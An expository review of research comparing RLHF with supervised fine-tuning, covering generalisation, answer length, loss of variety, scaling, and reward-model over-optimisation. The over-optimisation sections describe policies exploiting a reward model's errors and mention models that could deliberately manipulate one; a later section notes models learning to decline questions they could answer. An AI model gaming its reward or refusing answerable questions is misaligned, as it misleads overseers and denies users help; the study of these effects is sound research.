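The sample of 25 articles is too small to overturn the main result. GPT-4's figures for news amount to six wins for RLHF and two for SFT. They also imply that SFT's gap was twice as large as RLHF's, whereas the full test found similar gaps. But the study's only human check of its news result used this sample and found no advantage for RLHF. The better human evidence is OpenAI's 2020 experiment, in which labellers preferred the RLHF summaries of news.

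### Longer answers, and demonstrations from an RLHF model

Dubois and colleagues had crowdworkers compare the AlpacaFarm models with text-davinci-003 on the AlpacaEval instructions. Answer length changed along with the win rate:

| Method | Human win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7% | 951 |
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations | 44% | 278 |
| SFT on 52,000 demonstrations | 41% | 383 |
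| Further SFT on the answers people preferred | 38% | 371 |
| Best-of-16 | 51% | 565 |
| PPO | 55% | 496 to 683, depending on training time |

SFT produced most of the improvement over the base model, and PPO added 11 points. Training on 52,000 demonstrations, which covered all the instructions used for RLHF, worked no better than training on 10,000. So the objection that RLHF did better because it saw more prompts, which is serious for InstructGPT, is much weaker here. Further SFT on the preferred answers didn't help either, although it used the same human comparisons as PPO.

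Length is a bigger problem, because people chose the longer of two answers 62% of the time. If the SFT model's answers were longer than text-davinci-003's half the time and the PPO model's always were, this preference would raise the win rate by 12 points, about as much as PPO did. That is an upper limit on the effect of length itself, because longer answers often win by being more useful. But Dubois and colleagues could not tell whether PPO had improved accuracy or knowledge. When asked who made Berlin, the SFT model credited the German people, while the PPO model gave a short history that wrongly described Otto von Bismarck as a mayor.

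Length could matter even more for the sequential instructions, where RLHF had its one clear advantage in generalisation. Kirk and colleagues generated these instructions with a prompt that asked for tasks answerable in under 100 words, or roughly 600 characters. The PPO model's answers are usually about that long, but the SFT model's average only 278 characters, and a model that writes so little will struggle to complete three linked tasks. If length explains RLHF's advantage, users would still benefit from it, but SFT on longer demonstrations might provide the same benefit. Kirk and colleagues mention that longer answers complicate measuring diversity, and they complicate comparing win rates too.

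The AlpacaFarm SFT model learned from demonstrations written by text-davinci-003. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model based on human comparisons. The SFT model therefore learned to imitate an RLHF model whose outputs already reflected human preferences. This could make SFT look better than it would with ordinary human demonstrations.

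The choice of reference answers has the opposite effect. Dubois and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues both measured win rates against text-davinci-003, which a perfect imitator would beat only half the time. The SFT model's 44% was already close to that limit. PPO did not have this limit, because it was trained to produce answers that its own reward model scored highly. The instruction-following tests therefore compare imitation of one RLHF model with imitation followed by another round of RLHF, and they provide little evidence about how RLHF compares with good human demonstrations.

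### Five sizes of model

Kirk and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with OPT, a family of base models that Meta released in 2022, at 125M, 350M, 1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B parameters. They split the Reddit data in three ways, so that models trained on short posts were tested on long ones, models trained on posts with more negative sentiment were tested on more positive ones, and models trained on a relationships forum were tested on other forums. These shifts are milder than the one from Reddit to news. A separate reward model, trained on all the comparisons, scored the summaries.

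At 6.7B parameters, best-of-64 came first, RLHF second and SFT last in all three versions. But RLHF did better than best-of-64 at the middle sizes, and best-of-64 improved on SFT only in models larger than 350M.

The inaccuracy of the smallest reward models explains much of this. They predicted human choices with 48% accuracy at 125M parameters and 50% at 350M, no better than chance, and only 54% at 1.3B. Reinforcement learning against such a reward model can't teach human preferences. It may even have made the models worse, since the charted scores fall to about −2 for the RLHF models but only to about −0.5 for the SFT models.

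Kirk and colleagues also report that the generalisation gap shrank more clearly with model size under RLHF than under SFT. They say this partly justifies using RLHF on very large models, but the evidence is thin. The trend starts with models whose reward models had learned almost nothing, so it may only reflect RLHF's need for a working reward model. The average gaps were also less than a tenth of a point, on a scale where the models' scores differed by a point or more. RLHF's absolute scores rose with size at about the same rate as SFT's, so its lead did not grow.

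The scoring method probably favoured RLHF as well. The reward model used as a judge was trained on the same labellers' comparisons as the reward models used in RLHF training, so it would tend to share their biases. The SFT models had not been trained to score well on any of these reward models.

Other work from that year left the question open. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's Reddit experiment with open Pythia models and found that quality gains grew with model size. But a review, *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), noted that the literature still lacked a comprehensive comparison of how RLHF and SFT scale.

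### What RLHF does to variety

RLHF made the models' answers much less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured their variety in three ways. They counted distinct sequences of one to five words, correcting for length, used a neural network to estimate how similar the summaries were in meaning, and checked whether the summaries contradicted or implied one another.

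In the LLaMA models, RLHF roughly halved the variety of word sequences among summaries of a single post and clearly reduced the variety of meaning, but it made no meaningful difference on the third measure. The loss was greater in the 6.7B OPT models, where the score for word sequences fell from 0.79 under SFT to 0.07 under RLHF, and the score for meaning fell from 0.45 to 0.06. Sixteen summaries sampled from that RLHF model were almost identical.

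A model might give one fixed answer to each prompt and still answer different prompts differently. Kirk and colleagues therefore also took one summary from each of the 500 posts and measured how varied those summaries were. In the LLaMA models, RLHF reduced the variety by only a few hundredths. They see this as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF causes "mode collapse" across inputs, meaning that a model drifts towards one style whatever the prompt. Their OPT results suggest that the effect may shrink as models get larger. At 125M parameters, RLHF reduced the variety score for word sequences from 0.86 to 0.69, but at 6.7B the RLHF and SFT models had the same scores on all three measures.

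The idea that RLHF causes mode collapse came partly from users who noticed the narrow outputs of an earlier OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, and mistakenly blamed RLHF. The follow-up post *Update to mysteries of mode collapse* explains that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. Scale describes the model's training as SFT on human demonstrations and on highly scored samples from other models. SFT can therefore narrow a model's outputs too, at least when the training data includes samples selected by score.

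According to the formula for the RLHF optimum, when $\beta$ is as small as the 0.05 used here, almost all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answer, so variety falls. A stronger KL penalty should therefore restore much of the variety.

Kirk and colleagues tried penalty values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1, and found that stronger penalties led to less varied summaries and generally lower win rates. This is the opposite of what the formula predicts, so PPO must have ended up some way from the optimum. They don't explain why. A developer who wants varied answers therefore can't count on getting them by raising the penalty. Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be the better choice for tasks such as writing stories or searching for prompts that make a model misbehave.

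### A replication with newer models

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) repeated the Reddit-to-news test with two newer base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. It used the same human comparisons, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Besides PPO, it tested GRPO, which also trains on the model's own answers, and DPO, which learns directly from the comparisons. All the fine-tuned models below were trained only on Reddit data. The figures are win rates against human-written summaries.

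| Base model | Method | Reddit | News | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 points |
| OLMo-3-7B | None | 41.8% | 39.1% | 2.6 points |
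| OLMo-3-7B | SFT | 43.1% | 39.0% | 4.1 points |
| OLMo-3-7B | SFT, then PPO | 48.2% | 41.7% | 6.5 points |
| OLMo-3-7B | SFT, then GRPO | 51.1% | 42.8% | 8.3 points |

RLHF again beat SFT on news in absolute terms, by more than 20 points with Llama but only 3 or 4 with OLMo. The generalisation gap shrank a lot with Llama and grew slightly with OLMo, so the gap depends on the base model as well as the method.

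The Llama results also show that the gap can be misleading. PPO, GRPO and DPO all won 58% to 60% of comparisons on news, so a developer who cared only about news would have little reason to prefer one over the others. DPO has by far the largest gap only because it did so well on Reddit, and PPO has a negative gap partly because the model lost what it had learned about Reddit from SFT. Karouzos and colleagues attribute PPO's result partly to unstable training, not to a more general skill at summarising.

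On another task, RLHF did worse than SFT on unfamiliar inputs. Karouzos and colleagues trained models on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on questions from a cooking forum. With OLMo, the SFT model beat the reference answer 64% of the time, while the PPO and GRPO models beat it only 58% of the time, about the same as the base model. In a third task, safety training transferred poorly with both methods. After SFT on prompts about cybercrime, only 39% to 42% of answers to prompts about violence were safe. With Llama, 39.5% were safe after GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime data.

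The loss of variety did replicate. On news articles, the Llama model's score for variety of meaning was 0.46 after SFT, 0.35 after GRPO and 0.21 after PPO.

The choice of training data often mattered more than the choice of method. When Karouzos and colleagues added news summaries to the SFT data, Llama's win rate on news rose from 36% to 57%, almost matching the models trained with RLHF on Reddit data alone. SFT on news summaries written by a larger Llama model raised it to 83%, and GRPO with synthetic preference data built from the same summaries reached 80%.

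## Does the advantage over SFT grow with model size?

The statement that RLHF works better in larger models can mean several things, and each needs a different comparison.

| Claim | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Larger models give better answers after RLHF | Large RLHF models against small RLHF models |
| The margin over SFT widens | RLHF against SFT at the same size, repeated at several sizes |
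| Reward models improve | Large and small reward models, checked against people's choices |
| Side effects on general ability shrink | Test scores before and after RLHF, at several sizes |

The usual argument for RLHF in large models depends on its margin over SFT widening with model size. The other three claims can be true even if that margin shrinks. Suppose a small model scores 40% with SFT and 55% with RLHF, while a large model scores 60% with SFT and 70% with RLHF. The large RLHF model scores highest, but its margin over SFT is 10 points, compared with 15 for the small model. The experiments described so far gave no clear answer, since InstructGPT's results by size depended on the test and RLHF's lead did not grow with size in the OPT models.

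### Larger models are better at ranking answers

The belief that preferences help more at scale comes partly from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic. It compared two training methods on datasets of paired answers, one better than the other, using models of seven sizes from 13M to 52B parameters. Imitation learning, which is another name for SFT, trained a model to reproduce the better answer. Preference modelling trained it to give the better answer a higher score, using the reward-model loss described earlier. The researchers then measured how often each model ranked the better answer first in new pairs. An imitation model doesn't output a score, so they used the average log-probability it gave to each answer's tokens.

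Preference modelling clearly beat imitation on three datasets where the answers lay on a scale of quality, and its lead tended to grow with model size. These datasets were OpenAI's pairs of Reddit summaries, a test of which continuation of an event is most sensible, and a test of which of two situations is more pleasant. On six binary discrimination datasets, where an answer was simply right or wrong, preference modelling did little better than imitation at any size. One of these, for example, used Python functions that either passed their tests or failed them.

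Askell and colleagues find this fairly intuitive. Imitation has to use either a small set of excellent answers or a large set that includes mediocre ones. A preference model can learn from a pair of mediocre answers, because it needs only the difference between them.

But the experiment measured how well models rank answers, not how well they write them. The preference models had been trained to rank, while the imitation models' probabilities were a makeshift score. A model may write good summaries and still give a bland summary in common words a higher probability than a sharper one in rarer words. The result shows that a preference model judges answers better than an SFT model of the same size, which is useful for building a reward model. Askell and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion to this skill, but did not run any in this study.

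Their code experiment came closest to testing how well a model writes. A model wrote 100 versions of each function, and the researchers checked how often the top-ranked version was correct. Ranking by a preference model worked about as well as ranking by an imitation model. The imitation models were a strong baseline because they had already been trained on a lot of Python.

Anthropic's next study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), supports the claim that reward models improve with size. The researchers trained reward models at the same seven sizes on crowdworkers' choices between answers. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of parameters was multiplied by a given factor, although the trend was less regular for some datasets, including the Reddit summaries. Larger reward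 models also handled conflicting goals better. When the researchers gave comparisons about harmlessness ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% at 13M parameters and by 1.5% at 52B.

To test robustness, they split the comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The two scores agreed early in training but later diverged, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the reward model it was trained against. This happened later in training with larger reward models.

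*WorldPM* (2025), a later study of preference modelling at large scale, did not find the same improvement with scale in subjective domains. It suggests that judges' preferences about style may be the obstacle, and that better annotation would help more than further scaling. Developers most need human feedback on subjective questions, because no automatic check can replace it there.

### The alignment tax reversed, but against base models

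Bai and colleagues also trained policies at all seven sizes and gave them standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. RLHF severely reduced the scores of the small models, an effect called an alignment tax. At 13B and 52B parameters, it raised scores when the prompt contained no worked examples and left them about the same when it did. The researchers noted that studying only small models could therefore be misleading.

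The study compared RLHF models with base models. Anthropic had skipped the usual SFT stage and started RLHF from "context-distilled" models. To make one, the researchers put 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant into a base model's prompt, then trained a copy to make the same predictions without the prompt. The study therefore shows that RLHF did not make large models worse on these tests, but not that SFT would have done worse than RLHF.

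The bonus also disappeared when the prompt included worked examples. This suggests that RLHF mainly taught the large models to recognise what a question without examples called for, which SFT on demonstrations also teaches. Prompting alone can produce the same reversal. When Askell and colleagues put the 14 conversations before programming problems, the smaller models wrote worse code and the 13B and 52B models wrote better code. Bai and colleagues saw the same pattern after RLHF, and found that prompting their largest code model worked slightly better than training it with RLHF.

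Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated the difference between small and large models. Almost all the human comparisons were of answers written by 52B models, so the reward models were trained on few answers as clumsy as those they scored from small models. Bai and colleagues raise this possibility. They also listed the options in multiple-choice questions, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones, and they warn that this makes some of the improvements look more sudden than they are.

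Ouyang and colleagues did compare RLHF with SFT, and on several tests plain PPO fell further behind SFT as their models grew. The two projects used different data, starting models and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Together they give little reason to expect size alone to remove the alignment tax.

### How the margin itself changes

Bai and colleagues measured something close to the margin. They had crowdworkers chat with two models at once and choose between their replies, then converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. A gap of 100 Elo points means the higher-rated model wins 64% of the time, whether both models are weak or both are strong. This avoids the false trend that InstructGPT's fixed 175B opponent could create.

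On this scale, RLHF models outscored context-distilled models by roughly the same margin at every size. The context-distilled models are the study's closest equivalent to SFT models, though they learned from 14 conversations rather than thousands of demonstrations. The paper is often cited for the benefits of scale, but its best evidence on this question suggests that the advantage over SFT stays roughly constant as models grow.

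However, the judges may have missed some differences between the largest models. In the 2021 study, the Elo scores of prompted models rose steadily from 197M to 13B parameters and then barely changed at 52B. Askell and colleagues doubted that the two largest models were equal, and thought that crowdworkers with brief instructions and an incentive to finish quickly could not tell them apart. Judges like these would also understate any growth in the advantage over SFT among the largest models.

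Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of model size most directly, and on larger models, in *Does RLHF Scale?* They applied RLHF to SFT models with 9B, 32B and about 200B parameters from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University's GLM family. They then measured the gain over SFT on MATH (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science). With a 32B reward model, the average gain fell from 4.4 percentage points for the 9B policy to 1.9 points for the 200B policy, a pattern they call inverse scaling.

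One possible explanation is that the reward model stayed the same while the policy grew. Training with a 32B reward model may correct a 9B policy's mistakes but not a 200B policy's subtler ones. Hou and colleagues' scores for the 9B policy show that the size of the reward model matters. The gains below are averages over the same three tests, calculated from those scores.

| Reward model | Answers sampled per prompt in training | Gain from PPO over SFT |
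|---|---|---|
| 9B | 4 | 2.8 points |
| 32B | 4 | 4.5 points |
| 9B | 16 | 3.9 points |
| 32B | 16 | 4.8 points |

Good answers are also harder to tell apart than poor ones. In Anthropic's 2022 study, the final reward model matched people's choices on 74% of pairs from the earliest assistant. Accuracy fell to 70% when the answers were the best of several samples, and to 67% when they came from RLHF models. A stronger policy therefore needs a better reward model for its scores to be equally reliable.

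But the mismatch in size can't fully explain why the gains shrank. Hou and colleagues also used a 200B reward model, and they report that with every reward model they tried, gains shrank as the policy grew. They suspect that the reward models were inaccurate at every size, or that the training algorithm was at fault.

Another explanation is that stronger models have less room to improve. The 9B SFT model averaged 32% on the three tests, so it got about 68% of the questions wrong. A gain of 4.4 points removed roughly one in fifteen of those errors. If RLHF removed the same share of the 200B model's errors, its gain of 1.9 points would mean it averaged about 71% before RLHF. If it averaged much less than that, having less room to improve doesn't fully explain the smaller gain.

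The study is also only partly about human feedback. Its reward models learned from human preferences for general conversation, but from correct/incorrect labels for mathematics and code, which made up about 60% of the data. The trend with policy size comes from tests with right answers, and it could differ for conversation, where there is no obvious limit to how good a response can be.

Hou and colleagues trained the 9B policy with different reward models, and the 9B reward model produced better policies than the 32B one on AlignBench, a test of general conversation in Chinese. They suggest that the larger reward model had fitted noise in people's choices. This agrees with *WorldPM*'s finding that scale helps less in subjective domains, and it means a developer can't assume that enlarging both models would restore the margin over SFT.

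### What over-optimisation adds

Whether RLHF's advantage over SFT grows also depends on how far a developer can optimise a policy before it starts to exploit the reward model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In place of human judges, they used InstructGPT's 6B reward model as the "gold" standard of quality and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3M to 3B parameters, on most of those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. Because the gold model could score any answer without human judges, they could track both the gold and proxy scores throughout training.

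The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the SFT model it started from. The gains in gold score fitted two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly over-optimisation reduces that improvement. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty weight, which Gao and colleagues set to zero in most runs.) Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods.

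Setting the derivatives to zero gives the point where further optimisation starts to do harm. For best-of-N it is $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning it is $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d$. The exponential makes the peak very sensitive to $\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gain peaks at 0.74, at a KL divergence of 55. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.09 moves the peak to a KL divergence of 106 and raises the gain to 0.93.

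Gao and colleagues found that $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, while $\alpha$ hardly changed under reinforcement learning. Larger reward models therefore allowed more optimisation and a higher peak. This supports the claim that reward models improve with size and suggests that the margin over SFT could widen if only the reward model grew. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

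"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared two policy sizes, 1.2B and 6B, both starting from SFT on InstructGPT's demonstrations. The 6B policy began with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model any more than the smaller one. Repeating the comparison with a reward model of a different size gave similar results.

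Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the gold standard was a reward model that may make some of the same errors as the proxies. Still, the margin over SFT again shrank as the policy grew and the reward model stayed fixed, this time on ordinary instructions rather than mathematics problems. Gao and colleagues also caution against extrapolating their formulas to models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

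*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula for reinforcement learning to win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that it also describes DPO and similar methods. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. A larger policy might therefore learn something better from the same comparisons, but this result does not measure its lead over SFT.

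### Spread and data can matter more than size

A short calculation shows why a better SFT model may gain less. Suppose that the true quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the reward model is perfect. The RLHF optimum multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is once more the weight of the KL penalty. For a normal distribution, this moves the average up by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence is $K = \sigma^2/2\beta^2$, and eliminating $\beta$ gives

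$$\text{gain} = \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

At a given KL divergence, the gain in this formula depends on how much the model's answers vary, not on its number of parameters or starting quality. At a KL divergence of 8, a model with $\sigma = 1$ gains 4 points of reward, and a model with $\sigma = 0.5$ gains 2. If larger SFT models answer more consistently, RLHF has less variation to select from. This could explain the smaller gains that Gao and colleagues and Hou and colleagues found in larger policies, but so could other causes.

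Real reward models are imperfect because they learn from limited data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that under similar assumptions the gain from $M$ comparisons is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log M\}}$. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving the policy further brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. Extra data raises this limit slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the maximum gain by only 41%.

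The experiment testing this prediction used a 70B reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The square-root formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation at all three proxy sizes, which suggests that the number of comparisons limits the gain in much the same way whatever the size of the reward model, at least up to 4B. The experiment doesn't show how the gain changes with policy size, because all the answers came from one instruction-trained 4B model.

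### Newer scaling studies mostly use verifiable rewards

Since 2025, the largest studies of how reinforcement learning scales in language models have used verifiable rewards, so they aren't direct evidence about human feedback. They do show how reinforcement learning scales with model size when reward error, one suspected cause of Hou and colleagues' result, is nearly absent.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such experiments, mainly on mathematics with verifiable rewards. They fitted the share of problems solved, $R_C$, after an amount of compute $C$ with an S-shaped curve:

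$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the score at the start, $A$ is the ceiling the model approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest training run closely predicted the score at 100,000.

Khatri and colleagues compared an 8B model with Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17B of its parameters for each token. Scout had a much higher ceiling and exceeded the 8B model's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. This is strong evidence that larger models perform better after reinforcement learning, but it is not evidence that the margin widens. The margin is $A - R_0$, and a larger model can have a higher $A$ simply because it starts with a higher $R_0$. The researchers fitted their curves to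 performance on held-out problems from the training dataset, so the main results concern problems similar to those used in training.

Technical details of training can change the ceiling as much as a different model might. In one version of the training, computing the final layer at higher numerical precision raised the 8B model's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A study that found smaller gains in larger models might therefore have used a training recipe that suited small models better. The same may be true of the older RLHF experiments.

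A study with more model sizes gives a fuller picture, again with verifiable rewards. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, then repeated the work with Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B. On held-out problems, the error rate $L$ fell with compute $C$ according to

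$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $K_{\max}$, $N_0$ and $E(N)$ are fitted. The exponent $k$ measures how efficiently a model learns. It grew with model size, but the growth slowed markedly beyond 32B, and at small compute budgets the 32B model did better than the 72B model because it could take more training steps.

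This finding and Hou and colleagues' appear to conflict because the two studies measured gains differently. Hou and colleagues counted percentage points, while $k$ describes the proportion of errors removed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a small model has an error rate of 80% and $k = 0.05$, and a large one has an error rate of 40% and $k = 0.08$. Ten times as much compute reduces the small model's error rate to 71% and the large model's to 33%. The large model now makes 17% fewer errors and the small one 11% fewer, but the small model has gained 9 percentage points and the large one 7. Both "larger models learn more efficiently" and "larger models gain less" would be correct descriptions of this result.

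Experiments with video games, where the game supplies the reward, give another reason to distrust a smooth trend. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks, not language models, to play two games. Elo scores rose predictably with compute, but the average game score could not be extrapolated reliably. In one game, the best model size generally grew with the compute budget but shrank over part of the range. Zheng and colleagues argue that scaling laws need not exist for every reinforcement-learning task.

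Even where larger models learned more efficiently, their gains did not transfer more widely to other subjects. Tan and colleagues' mathematics-trained models improved steadily on unseen mathematics, from grade-school problems to competition questions, but only marginally in programming and science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

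## What can preferences and scores teach that demonstrations cannot?

The experiments so far measure whether RLHF beats SFT but don't explain why it should. Most explanations start from the data. A demonstration shows one good answer, while a comparison or score provides information about other answers the model might give, including bad ones.

### People can judge answers they could not write

Many people can tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either. An SFT model that imitated its demonstrators perfectly would write only as well as they do, so their writing ability seems to limit how good the model can get. In RLHF, people only have to choose between answers, and the model can keep improving as long as they can tell which is better.

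Even an unreliable judge can help improve on imitation. Suppose the quality of a writer's answers follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A perfect imitator of the writer also averages 0. A judge who always picks the better of two answers gets an average of 0.56, and one who picks the worse answer a quarter of the time still gets 0.28.

But the demonstrators' average ability isn't a strict limit. Suppose 60% of them answer a question correctly and the rest all make different mistakes. An SFT model that matches them is right 60% of the time if it samples its answers, but it is always right if it gives its most likely answer, which is the correct one. Developers can also collect several demonstrations for each prompt and train on the best, which brings human judgement into SFT. The limit is therefore more of a problem for a fixed set of mediocre demonstrations,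 such as the Reddit summaries in OpenAI's 2020 experiment, than for SFT in general.

Human judgement also has limits, and comparisons lose their advantage wherever people can't recognise the better answer. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman discussed this problem in an April 2023 talk on truthfulness at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he said that RLHF relied on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that labellers were finding it hard to keep up with the models.

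### A synonym costs as much as a false statement

The SFT loss can penalize a wrong year and a harmless synonym equally, but a reward model can give the wrong year a low score without penalizing the synonym.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Yoav Goldberg (2023) considers this perhaps the most intuitive argument against SFT but not a convincing one, because SFT works very well in practice and reinforcement learning is difficult. The argument is also doubtful mathematically, since an SFT model with enough demonstrations learns the demonstrators' mixture of answers. If half of them call some talks "brief" and half call them "short", the model will use each word about half the time, but it will almost never give a wrong year that hardly any of them wrote. The argument therefore matters only when data or model capacity is limited and reducing one kind of error leaves another in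 place. That is true of every real model, but the size of the effect is unknown.

Even if the effect is large, it is a reason to score whole answers, which can be done without human preferences. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extracts a reward from the demonstrations themselves and uses it to optimise whole sequences. Goldberg suggests letting the model write its own answer and having a second model check whether that answer means the same as the demonstration. The Kempner Institute's *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* argues that SFT never evaluates a model on its own output, and proposes another objective for whole answers. A single score has the opposite weakness to the token-level loss, because it doesn't show which parts of the answer were good or bad.

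### Negative feedback

Goldberg finds a second argument more persuasive. Demonstrations show a learner only correct answers, so a careless or hostile teacher can mislead it by leaving out important examples. A learner that can try its own answers and learn which are wrong is much harder to mislead, as long as the teacher is truthful. For example, demonstrations that cite real papers are consistent with two rules, "cite papers that exist" and "write something that looks like a citation". Marking one invented citation as wrong rules out the second rule.

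SFT does push down the answers it doesn't demonstrate, because probabilities must add up to 1. At each position the model computes a number $z_k$ for every possible token $k$ and converts these numbers into probabilities $\pi_k$. If the demonstrated token is $y$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \pi_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all others. Training therefore pushes down each alternative in proportion to its current probability. The model's most likely mistake gets a strong push, but an equally likely good alternative gets the same one.

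It might seem that SFT could get negative feedback cheaply by treating the demonstration as the better answer and the model's own answer as the worse one. A method called SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) does this. But Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that a linear version of SPIN makes exactly the same average update as SFT. The extra term averages $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the model's own answers, and

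$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Training against all of the model's answers, good and bad alike, has no effect on average. In this linear case, negative feedback adds something only if a person or a reward model has judged which answers are bad. This supports using comparisons or scores, but not necessarily reinforcement learning, since DPO also learns from rejected answers. Goldberg, though, defines reinforcement learning broadly enough to include any method with an external scoring function.

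### Does copying answers teach a model to invent them?

In his Berkeley talk, Schulman argued that SFT can teach a model to make things up. The Decoder reports his example of a demonstration that gives "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the base model has already learned this fact, SFT teaches it to state what it has learned; otherwise, SFT teaches it to name a film without having learned the answer. The demonstration is correct in both cases, and its writer can't tell which one applies.

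Goldberg considers this the main reason for using reinforcement learning. He limits the argument to questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge, which excludes tasks like summarising a supplied text or writing a story. When a demonstration contains a fact the model doesn't know, the model may simply memorise it, which does little harm or good. Or it may generalise and learn to give a plausible answer whether or not it knows the right one.

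The post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* explains the problem in terms of probability. (Behaviour cloning is another name for imitation learning.) Let $h$ be a fact that the demonstrator knows and the model doesn't. The model's best imitation of the demonstrator is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(h)\, P(y \mid x, h),$$

where $P(h)$ is the probability the model gives to each possible version of the fact. Sampling from this formula is equivalent to guessing $h$ and then writing as confidently as someone who knew it. If the model gives "Solo" a probability of 30% and the demonstrators always name a film, the best imitator also always names a film and is right 30% of the time.

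The mismatch can also make a model too cautious. A demonstrator who knows less than the model will look up or ask about things the model already knows, and the model will learn to do the same. Both errors are likely when a small model learns from a larger one's answers. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more often. Goldberg adds that they might also decline questions they could have answered, because ChatGPT had declined them.

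### When it pays to say "I don't know"

Scores can make a model's best choice depend on what it knows. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 3. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - 3(1 - p) = 4p - 3,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 75%.

| Chance of being right | Average score for answering | Better choice |
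|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.8 | Answer |
| 80% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 60% | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 30% | −1.8 | "I don't know" |

If these four kinds of question are equally common, a model that always answers scores −0.35 points on average, while one that answers only above the threshold scores 0.25. With a penalty of $c$ points for a wrong answer, the threshold is $c/(1+c)$. If there is no penalty, any guess is worth making, so reinforcement learning with the wrong scores can also teach a model to invent answers.

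A model can follow such a rule only if it has some sense of what it knows. Schulman thought models had this sense, at least for simple questions. A 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, cited in Stanford lecture slides, found that models' confidence matched their accuracy better as the models got larger.

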